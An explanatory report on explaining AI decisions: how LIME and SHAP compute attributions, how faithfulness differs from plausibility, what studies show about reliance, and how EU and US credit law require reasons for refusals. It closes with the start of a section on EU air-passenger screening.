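# Explaining AI decisions in security and other high-stakes settings: what is required and what explanations deliver

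## What it means to explain an AI decision, and who asks for it

An explanation of an AI decision is information given to a person about why an AI system produced a particular output, or about how the system works in general. Explainable AI is the field that develops such explanations. It is needed because most current systems learn their rules from examples, and a learned rule can consist of millions of numbers that nobody wrote or can read through. When such a system refuses a loan or blocks a file, the people involved often see little more than a score. Legislators, regulators and professional users increasingly want reasons as well.

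For example, a supplier might email an invoice spreadsheet to a company's finance department. A malware detector scores the file 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the company's threshold of 0.50, so the mail server holds the message and alerts the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews security alerts and decides which need action. The analyst on shift wants to know whether the file is malicious and where in it to look. The supplier wants to know why the invoice never arrived and what to change so that the next one does. A regulator examining the company's filtering will care more about which data the detector uses and whether anyone can challenge its output. The developer wants to know whether the detector has learned to recognise malware or only an incidental pattern in its training examples.

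One explanation will rarely serve all four. Even for the person affected, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, distinguish three aims: to understand the decision, to have grounds to contest it, and to learn what would bring a different result next time. They also note that machine-learning researchers had mostly designed explanations for debugging, whereas legal scholars wanted the internal logic of a decision to judge whether it was lawful.

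### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution is a list of inputs, each with a number for how much it moved the output. For the spreadsheet, the list might be "unknown sender, 0.35; macro, 0.45" (a macro is a small program stored inside a document). Attributions can also be negative. In a medical example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

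A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. Their ideal is the "closest possible world", the smallest change that flips the result, but they concede that several counterfactuals may help more than the closest one, since people cannot change every fact about themselves. For example, the supplier can send a spreadsheet without a macro more easily than he can acquire a history of past emails to the company. A company can also give a counterfactual without explaining the model's internals, which helps it protect trade secrets.

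For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions said to have influenced the output. For text classifiers, the equivalent is highlighted words. A written rationale gives the reasons in sentences. Some systems use a separate text generator to produce one. Language models can write one on request, or write out a chain of thought, the text that serves as their reasoning before they answer or act.

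Most of these are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate step produces them after the model has made its decision. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can read its calculation directly, such as a short points table. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". However, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can take in even a linear model, which merely adds up weighted inputs, if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to the result.

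### How LIME and SHAP compute their numbers

Two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, dominate the cases that follow, and a detector with only two inputs is enough to show how both work. Suppose it gives these scores:

| Sender | Macro | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known | No | 0.10 |
| Unknown | No | 0.30 |
| Known | Yes | 0.40 |
| Unknown | Yes | 0.90 |

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour near one case. It first describes the input as pieces a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, whatever form of data the model uses. It then makes many copies of the input, switches off a random selection of pieces in each, and records the model's score for every copy. Copies closer to the original count for more. Each gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls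 with distance. Finally, LIME selects a small number of pieces and fits a weighted linear model to the scores. The explanation consists of that model's coefficients, one for each selected piece.

With two inputs, four copies cover every possibility, so random sampling is unnecessary. If the original spreadsheet has a weight of 1, the copies with one feature switched off have a weight of ½ each, and the copy with neither feature has a weight of ¼, the best fit assigns 0.40 to the unknown sender and 0.50 to the macro. With equal weights, the coefficients become 0.35 and 0.45, although the detector has not changed. Neither fit reproduces the score of 0.90 exactly (the first gives about 0.87, the second 0.825), because the two features together raise the detector's score by more than the sum of their separate effects, which a linear model cannot represent.

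Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even in the neighbourhood of the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also note that the choice of pieces can fail. For example, no selection of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They considered LIME fairly robust to the noise from random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook, since a second draw around the same file can yield somewhat different coefficients.

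LIME did well on the developer's question in an early test. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same predictions with the influential image regions marked. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model; afterwards, 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The students were in a different position from an analyst deciding about one file, because they had training in machine learning and were judging a whole model, at leisure, with a flaw that anyone could see once the snow was marked.

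SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds. Lundberg and Lee treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The attribution φ for input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The bracketed term is the change in output when *i* is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before *i*, so the formula averages the effect of adding *i* over all orderings.

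Two inputs can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of ½. If the sender comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of 0.20. If it comes after the macro, it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.90, an increase of 0.50. The sender's attribution is the average of these increases, 0.35. The macro adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.45. The two attributions add up to 0.80, which is the rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.90.

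Lundberg and Lee call this exact match local accuracy. They add two other conditions. Missing inputs must get zero attribution. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum, only the Shapley formula meets all three conditions. They also show that a LIME-style regression recovers the same values if one particular set of weights replaces LIME's own weights, which they describe as heuristic.

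The proof determines how to divide the score only after someone has chosen what an absent input means. Every attribution compares the decision with a baseline, which can be a single case or a population. The baseline above was a file from a known sender without a macro. In a department where every spreadsheet has macros, a known sender with a macro might be a more natural baseline. The score then rises from 0.40 to 0.90, with all of the 0.50 attributed to the sender and nothing to the macro. SHAP normally uses an average over a population as its baseline. Computing the full formula also takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs already form more than a million groups. Practical versions therefore estimate the values, often assuming that inputs vary independently of one another.

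The two numbers also don't show how the features interact. The unknown sender alone adds 0.20, and the macro alone adds 0.30. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it evenly between them. A detector that always added 0.35 for an unknown sender and 0.45 for a macro would produce the same attributions for this file. But if the sender were known, that detector would score the file 0.55, above the threshold, while the actual detector would score it 0.40.

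The attributions also do not show whether the file is malicious, which is the analyst's main question. They explain the score, and the score may be wrong. A harmless invoice from a new supplier would get the same 0.35 and 0.45 as a real attack. Nor do the attributions establish cause and effect outside the model. An unknown sender does not make a spreadsheet dangerous, and adding the sender to the address book would lower the score without making the file safer. The same limits apply to counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues state that counterfactuals describe only what a decision-maker's belief depends on. Their example is someone who finds a person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn, which may accurately explain the belief but is not evidence that astrology is true.

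### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system reached its output. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two properties and that this confusion is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

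This risk is clearest in written rationales. A generator trained on explanations written by people learns to produce text that resembles them, but nothing in that training makes the text reflect the model's calculation. Readers do not reliably catch the problem. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) draws on earlier experiments in which people tended to believe plausible-sounding explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

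An explanation can improve people's decisions without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. A faithful explanation, meanwhile, can be useful because it looks strange. Suppose the detector had scored the spreadsheet mainly on its language setting. A faithful explanation would look odd to the analyst and give her a reason to doubt the score. A developer who polished explanations until they looked sensible would remove that warning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

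People cannot see the model's calculation, so their opinion of an explanation measures only its plausibility. Checking faithfulness requires tests on the model, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg think a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs verification too. Because an explanation loses something when it simplifies, they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or group of inputs than look for a counterexample that disqualifies it everywhere.

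### Trust, reliance and the detection of errors

Experiments on whether explanations help the people who receive them have measured several things, including stated trust and reliance. Stated trust is an attitude that researchers record with questionnaires, while reliance is whether the person follows the AI output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two do not rise and fall together, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

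Following a system is desirable only when the system is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets out a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with correct recommendations and disagreeing with incorrect ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Error detection is narrower than appropriate reliance because it measures only how many of the AI's errors the person caught.

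The following figures are invented. Analysts judge 100 attachments with the help of a detector that is right about 80 and wrong about 20.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Outputs followed (reliance) | 72 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Right outputs accepted | 60 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Right outputs accepted and wrong outputs rejected (appropriate reliance) | 68 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
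| Wrong outputs rejected (errors detected) | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Trust rises, and appropriate reliance rises by ten points. All of the improvement in reliance comes from cases where the detector was right and the analysts had previously overruled it. They still miss 12 of the detector's 20 mistakes, so the gain, though real, does not help an organisation that assigned them to catch those mistakes.

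Experiments have produced this pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged a review alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise the answer. The initial judgement shows whether a person who agrees with the AI was persuaded or already thought so, and it allows two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that people corrected after receiving right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that people kept after receiving wrong advice.

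Half the participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted words in the text. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% in this group and 29.6% in the group without explanations, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 69.5% and 71.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average trust was nearly the same, at 4.4 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the greater readiness to accept correct advice. Neither group met Schemmer and colleagues' stricter standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and AI together to outperform either alone.

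*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar outcome for written explanations, which raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was again not a reliable difference.

It is uncertain how far such results carry over to professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers. The review lists feature-based explanations among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though results across the field are mixed and studies measure appropriate reliance in different ways. Interventions that made people engage with the task, such as requiring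 them to think before accepting the AI's advice, did better.

### Where the demand came from

The wish for AI systems to explain their decisions is older than machine learning. Early expert systems applied if-then rules written by people, so they could answer a "why" question by displaying the rule they had used. Wachter and colleagues reproduce an example in which a system recommends a tax cut and, when the user asks why, replies that the preconditions for a tax cut are high inflation and trade deficits and that current conditions include both. Learned models have no such rule to display. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a research programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which sought learning systems that users could understand, manage and trust to the right degree.

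In the same year the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman used the phrase "right to explanation" in the title of a paper. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the regulation contained no such right, while Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued in the same journal that it contained a "right to legibility". Wachter and colleagues added that even a binding right would cover few cases, because it would apply only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An applicant refused a loan could lose the right to an explanation if a loan officer had taken a real part in the decision. They proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations for all automated decisions, including favourable ones, whatever the law required. The EU's Court of Justice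 did not rule on what a person may demand to know about the logic of an automated decision until 2025, in a case about credit scoring.

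## A refused credit application: what the law asks and what lists of reasons deliver

The dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because of an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the result. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to add to what it had already told her.

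Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour. The company gave her no further information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court that took her case found clear signs that the information was wrong as well as insufficient. The score she had received indicated very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

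The court appointed an expert, who said CK would need the personal data used in the assessment, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own, calculated with the same rule, so that CK could verify all this. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

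### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

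In December 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that computing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, even if another company makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies if the other company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes or ends a contract.

In CK's case the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation". Legal scholars had disputed since 2016 whether this right existed. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. The company must therefore give the person a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

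The phrase "actually applied" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a clear and convincing account of some other calculation would not meet the duty. The Court said that if the Vienna court establishes that the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described, the company must explain the difference and how it reached the real result.

The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet the requirement, and that a company must explain its system even if the system is complex. CK therefore gained a right to an explanation, but no automatic right to everything on the expert's list.

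The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it transparent enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. However, the Court did not say which changes a company must report or how many, and it did not endorse a technical method.

Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The outcome may be partial disclosure, but it should not be a refusal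 to provide any information.

This arrangement also bears on the Vienna court's worry that a company could give a false explanation without anyone noticing. CK can check her own data, because the GDPR gives her a separate right to see them, but she can rarely check the calculation. An authority can check it, since Article 58 lets it require a company to hand over all the information the authority needs for its work.

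BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, read the judgment broadly in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argued that an explanation must be detailed enough for a consumer to recognise a possible breach of the law and decide whether to complain. BEUC wants the same standard for the separate right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act, and in January 2026 it was asking the EU for guidelines that set this standard. It fears that without them the right will become a formality.

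### Reasons for refusal in US law

American lenders have a narrower and more detailed duty. When they refuse an application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require them to send an "adverse action notice" within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule's provision that it is not enough to cite internal standards or to tell applicants that they failed to achieve a qualifying score.

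*Comment for 1002.9* is the official commentary on the rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B. It requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even one such as "age of automobile", whose connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant. No fixed number of reasons is required, but the bureau considers more than four unlikely to help.

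The notice can nevertheless be very short. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If an applicant reads "late payments" and has never paid late, she can spot the error in her record. If her record is correct, she learns which factor counted against her, but not how much it would have to change. The European ruling suggests that applicants should get this missing information, while US law is more definite about which factors a lender must name.

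As lenders adopted machine learning, the CFPB issued two circulars. In May 2022 it confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). In September 2023 it addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons accurately described the real one (CFPB, 2023).

Neither circular is in effect in 2026. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the bureau reasoned that no one can claim to have relied on guidance that went beyond the law, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if doing so was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens.

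The withdrawal affects notices less than it may appear to, because the circulars explained a duty that the Act, Regulation B and the commentary still impose. It did remove a federal statement, addressed to the agencies that enforce the law, that complexity does not excuse lenders from this duty. The commentary also requires accuracy, so ticking a box on a sample form is not enough if the box misdescribes the scored factor. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), from another law firm, Venable, adds that state examiners, private plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents and may continue to apply them.

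The bureau amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the notices. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* describes this as part of a coordinated federal effort, and notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already removed such liability from its fair-lending handbook in 2025. Many state laws still impose this liability.

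### One refusal and several correct lists

Both legal systems assume that a refusal has reasons which a truthful lender can report. An invented lender with a very simple score shows how much choice remains even when the lender hides nothing:

Score = 500 + 4 × income in thousands − 60 × late payments + 3 × months of credit history

The lender approves applicants who score at least 620. One applicant has an income of 30,000, one late payment and ten months of credit history. Her score is 500 + 120 − 60 + 30 = 590, so she is 30 points short.

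To say which factor hurt her most, the lender has to compare her with someone. Under the commentary to Regulation B, the lender may look for the factors on which her points fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those at or slightly above the passing score. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The table shows the calculation for three reference groups. The brackets give each group's average income in thousands, late payments and months of history.

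| Reference group | Group's score | Income | Late payments | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (40, 0.5, 30) | 720 | −40 | −30 | −60 |
| Approved applicants with similar incomes (32, 0, 16) | 676 | −8 | −60 | −18 |
| Applicants just above the cut-off (31, 0.25, 5) | 624 | −4 | −45 | +15 |

Each entry is the factor's weight times the difference between the applicant and the group. Compared with all applicants, for example, her history contributes 3 × (10 − 30) = −60 points. Each row adds up to the gap between her score and the group's. Because the score is a sum of separate factors, the Shapley calculation behind SHAP would produce the same numbers.

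Her main problem is a short credit history when she is compared with all applicants, but the late payment when she is compared with approved applicants on similar incomes. Both lists are correct, since neither misstates the formula or her data. Her history counts in her favour when she is compared with applicants who only just passed, so a notice based on that comparison would leave it out. The two comparisons that the commentary names can therefore give the same applicant different principal reasons.

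If there were only three factors, a notice could list them all and their order would hardly matter. A lender with hundreds of inputs and room for about four reasons has to cut the list, and the reference group then determines which reasons the applicant sees.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit-bureau records. Their model was a large collection of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the credit available on her credit cards and other revolving accounts. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap. Her use of revolving credit contributed most when the comparison group was passing applicants with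 more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, even though the model and her record were unchanged.

When a lender compares an applicant with people like her, any trait she shares with the whole group drops out of the explanation. If everyone in the group had the same late payment as she did, late payments would contribute nothing to the explanation of an additive score, however heavily the score penalised them. A lender might still defend this comparison as fairer because it uses similar people. But a comparison with applicants just above the cut-off better fits the question a refused person is likely to ask, which is what separated her from those the lender approved. An applicant can interpret the list of reasons only if she knows which group the lender used, and the rule does not oblige the lender to tell her.

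*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the GDPR, includes a SHAP chart for a refused credit application. The chart shows how the applicant's features lowered the score for "good credit" from the average of 0.7 to 0.32. The system chose whichever of two outcomes scored higher, so approval required a score above 0.5. The chart therefore accounts for a fall of 0.38, more than twice the 0.18 by which the applicant missed approval.

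Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish the reasons for a score from evidence about whether the applicant will default. Suppose an applicant's estimated risk of default is 10% based on the rest of her credit record and 20% once her revolving credit is included. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, which measures what the revolving credit adds to the evidence. If her payment history had already revealed the same financial stress, the revolving credit might add almost nothing, yet much of her low score might still be attributed to it. A factor can therefore be the true principal reason for a refusal while providing little independent evidence of risk.

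### What would have changed the decision

For the refused applicant with 590 points, a counterfactual explanation needs no reference group. She needs 30 more points, and several changes would supply them:

- Ten more months of credit history would bring her to exactly 620.
- An income of 37,500 instead of 30,000 would do the same.
- Five more months of history together with an income of 33,750 would also be enough.
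- Without the late payment she would have scored 650.

These statements serve different purposes. If the late payment is an error in her record, she now knows that correcting it would reverse the decision, so a complaint is worth making. If she did pay late, she cannot undo it, and waiting ten months is the more useful suggestion. But that suggestion is only a forecast, because the lender may change the formula or she may miss another payment.

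The lists of reasons could have misled her here. In the comparison with all applicants, her late payment accounts for only 30 points because applicants average half a late payment each, but removing it would gain her 60. In the comparison with applicants who narrowly passed, her credit history is no disadvantage, yet ten more months of it would get her approved.

Counterfactuals also require someone to choose which change to report, and there is no natural mathematical way to decide whether ten months is a smaller change than 7,500 of income. A lender could report only the hardest change, or one the applicant cannot make. Counterfactuals can also reveal part of the formula. An applicant who knows her score, the cut-off and the ten-month figure can work out that each month is worth three points. Each counterfactual reveals much less about a complicated model, but some of the trade-secret dispute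 remains.

### What the impossibility results rule out

In the invented score, an applicant who knew the reference group could recover a factor's weight from its attribution. This is not possible in general with a flexible model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a person who sees only the attributions can infer about how changing one input would affect the model's output. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower her score.

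Their main theorem shows that an attribution method that is both complete and linear is not guaranteed to give useful answers about changes to the input. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap from the baseline, which is Lundberg and Lee's condition of local accuracy. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case.

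It also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. A single suitable training example is enough for this.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and to bend freely elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this condition.

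An example with income alone shows why these assumptions cause problems. An applicant earns 30,000 and is compared with a reference applicant who earns 40,000. In one model, each extra thousand of income adds four points, so she scores 40 points less than the reference applicant. In another, the score falls slightly between 28,000 and 32,000 and then climbs steeply, and she again scores 40 points less. Her income gets an attribution of −40 in both models, so she cannot tell from the attribution whether a small pay rise would raise her score, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

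Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist under their assumptions. They express the result as a limit on any test that uses only the attributions:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose the test is meant to distinguish models in which the score rises with income from models in which it does not. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly identifies a model of the first kind, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly identifies one of the second kind, each measured on the model of that kind where the test does worst. If the specificity is 80%, the sensitivity can be at most 20%. Guessing at random without the attributions could achieve the same result.

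Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on guarantees across a whole family of models, so the result does not imply that every attribution misleads. Because real lenders might not use models as contrived as those in the proof, they also tested a very simple family of curves that does not meet the theorem's flexibility condition. The attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models.

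They then ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten neural networks on each and checking 20 examples per network. For each example, they varied one input by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, recorded the network's output, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, both at finding which direction of change would help and at finding which inputs the network was sensitive to. On simple tables of data, LIME and methods that use the model's local slope could do better. On images, no method did much better than chance.

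This evidence may not fully apply to credit. Tree-based models like Sudjianto and Burakov's produce steps instead of slopes, so they do not strictly meet the theorem's second assumption, although enough small steps can imitate a slope. The experiments used neural networks. The theorem also does not affect simple additive scorecards, because attribution methods generally identify linear models correctly.

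The theorem limits only what people can learn from attributions. Anyone with access to the model can change the income figure, run the model again and read the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct test once someone has defined the question precisely. A lender can easily run it, and could use it to produce the information the CJEU described about how different data would have changed the result. Applicants can run it only if the lender lets them.

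*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) addresses a different problem, which arises when two inputs carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. A lender that trains its model twice on the same data, with different random starting points, may get two equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio. No ranking can put one input above the other, stay the same for both models, and correctly describe each. The argument requires only that two such models exist. It would fail if the inputs were unrelated and every good model relied on them in the same order.

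The preprint, by independent researchers, reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and concludes that a notice naming income as the primary reason can be a coin flip. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which concerns an input's overall importance in a model, not one applicant's list of reasons. The preprint proposes averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties where inputs are interchangeable. This would suit a researcher who wants to know what matters in the data. A lender that used one model to refuse someone would struggle to use it, because Regulation B requires the factors the lender actually scored, and the average describes 25 or more models, at most one of which made the decision.

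### Checking the reasons

A lender legally required to give accurate reasons needs a way to check their accuracy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can contradict one another. A sufficiency test keeps only the inputs that an explanation names and checks how much of the original output remains. A comprehensiveness test removes those inputs and checks how much the output falls. An infidelity test alters the inputs and compares the resulting changes in output with the changes that the attributions predict.

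Suppose a model's input records the same late payment in two fields. Either field alone adds 40 points of risk, and having both adds no more. A short credit history adds another 30, for a total of 70. One explanation names the first late-payment field, and another names the short history. Two tests can both measure this model correctly and still rank the explanations differently. The sufficiency test keeps only the named field. The late payment alone gives 40 points and the history alone gives 30, so the late payment ranks higher. The comprehensiveness test removes the named field. Removing the first late-payment field leaves the risk at 70, because the second field still adds 40 points, but removing the history lowers it to 40, so the history ranks higher.

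Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that these have to be justified by reference to the setting. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing a fixed number of reasons by their average Shapley contribution relative to reference records. In their view, the rules and purposes of adverse action notices support some of the procedure's choices and leave others unsettled. A lender that reports a high faithfulness score should therefore also report which test it used and why that test suits a refusal notice.

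The duplicated late payment has a simpler remedy. A lender can group fields that describe the same thing before calculating anything. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit balance, credit limit and the percentage in use as one block, because any two determine the third and changing one alone would create a record that no applicant could have. They used a simulation, where they could calculate the true values, to compare ways of estimating how much evidence each block supplies about default. Fitting simpler models to the main model's predictions gave the most accurate estimates, provided the main model was itself accurate. They also applied the method to real home-equity credit records from the scoring company FICO, but the true values there are unknown, so the results can illustrate the estimates but can't confirm them.

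All these tests depend on the lender wanting its explanations to be right. A deployer can make a discriminatory model produce innocuous attributions, so an auditor cannot rule out discrimination by examining the attributions alone. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work on how providers can, even without deliberate deception, use the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations to select ones that are hard to contest. Choosing the reference group is an easy way to do this, since comparing the applicant with people who share their postcode will make the postcode look irrelevant.

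An auditor therefore needs to be able to run the model that made the decisions, on the records it used. She can then change one input at a time and compare refusals and later defaults across groups of applicants. If she also wants attributions, she should choose the reference groups herself before she sees the results. In the EU, a data protection authority can use Article 58 of the GDPR to get this access. US lenders must still give accurate reasons. However, Regulation B stopped treating unequal outcomes alone as a ground for liability in July 2026, so such claims now depend largely on state law.

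## Screening air passengers: explanation duties in policing and border security

The right to an explanation that CK used against a credit assessment company does not apply to the police units that screen air passengers. The Court of Justice of the European Union set this limit in *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022). The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, had challenged a Belgian law of December 2016 that implements the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. A PNR is the file an airline keeps on a booking. It includes the passenger's name and contact details, travel dates, itinerary, means of payment, baggage and any general remarks.

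Airlines must send passenger records to a national passenger information unit, which searches them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The GDPR applies when the airline collects and sends the data, but a separate directive on police data applies instead once the unit processes it. That directive lets people ask to see their own data, but its right of access does not mention the logic of an automated decision.

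The Court upheld the PNR Directive but read it narrowly. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), says that powers under the directive must be limited to what is strictly necessary. For example, a country that faces no genuine terrorist threat may not extend the system to flights within the EU. The Court also restricted how computers may select passengers and specified what people must be able to find out about the selection.

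### How the matching works

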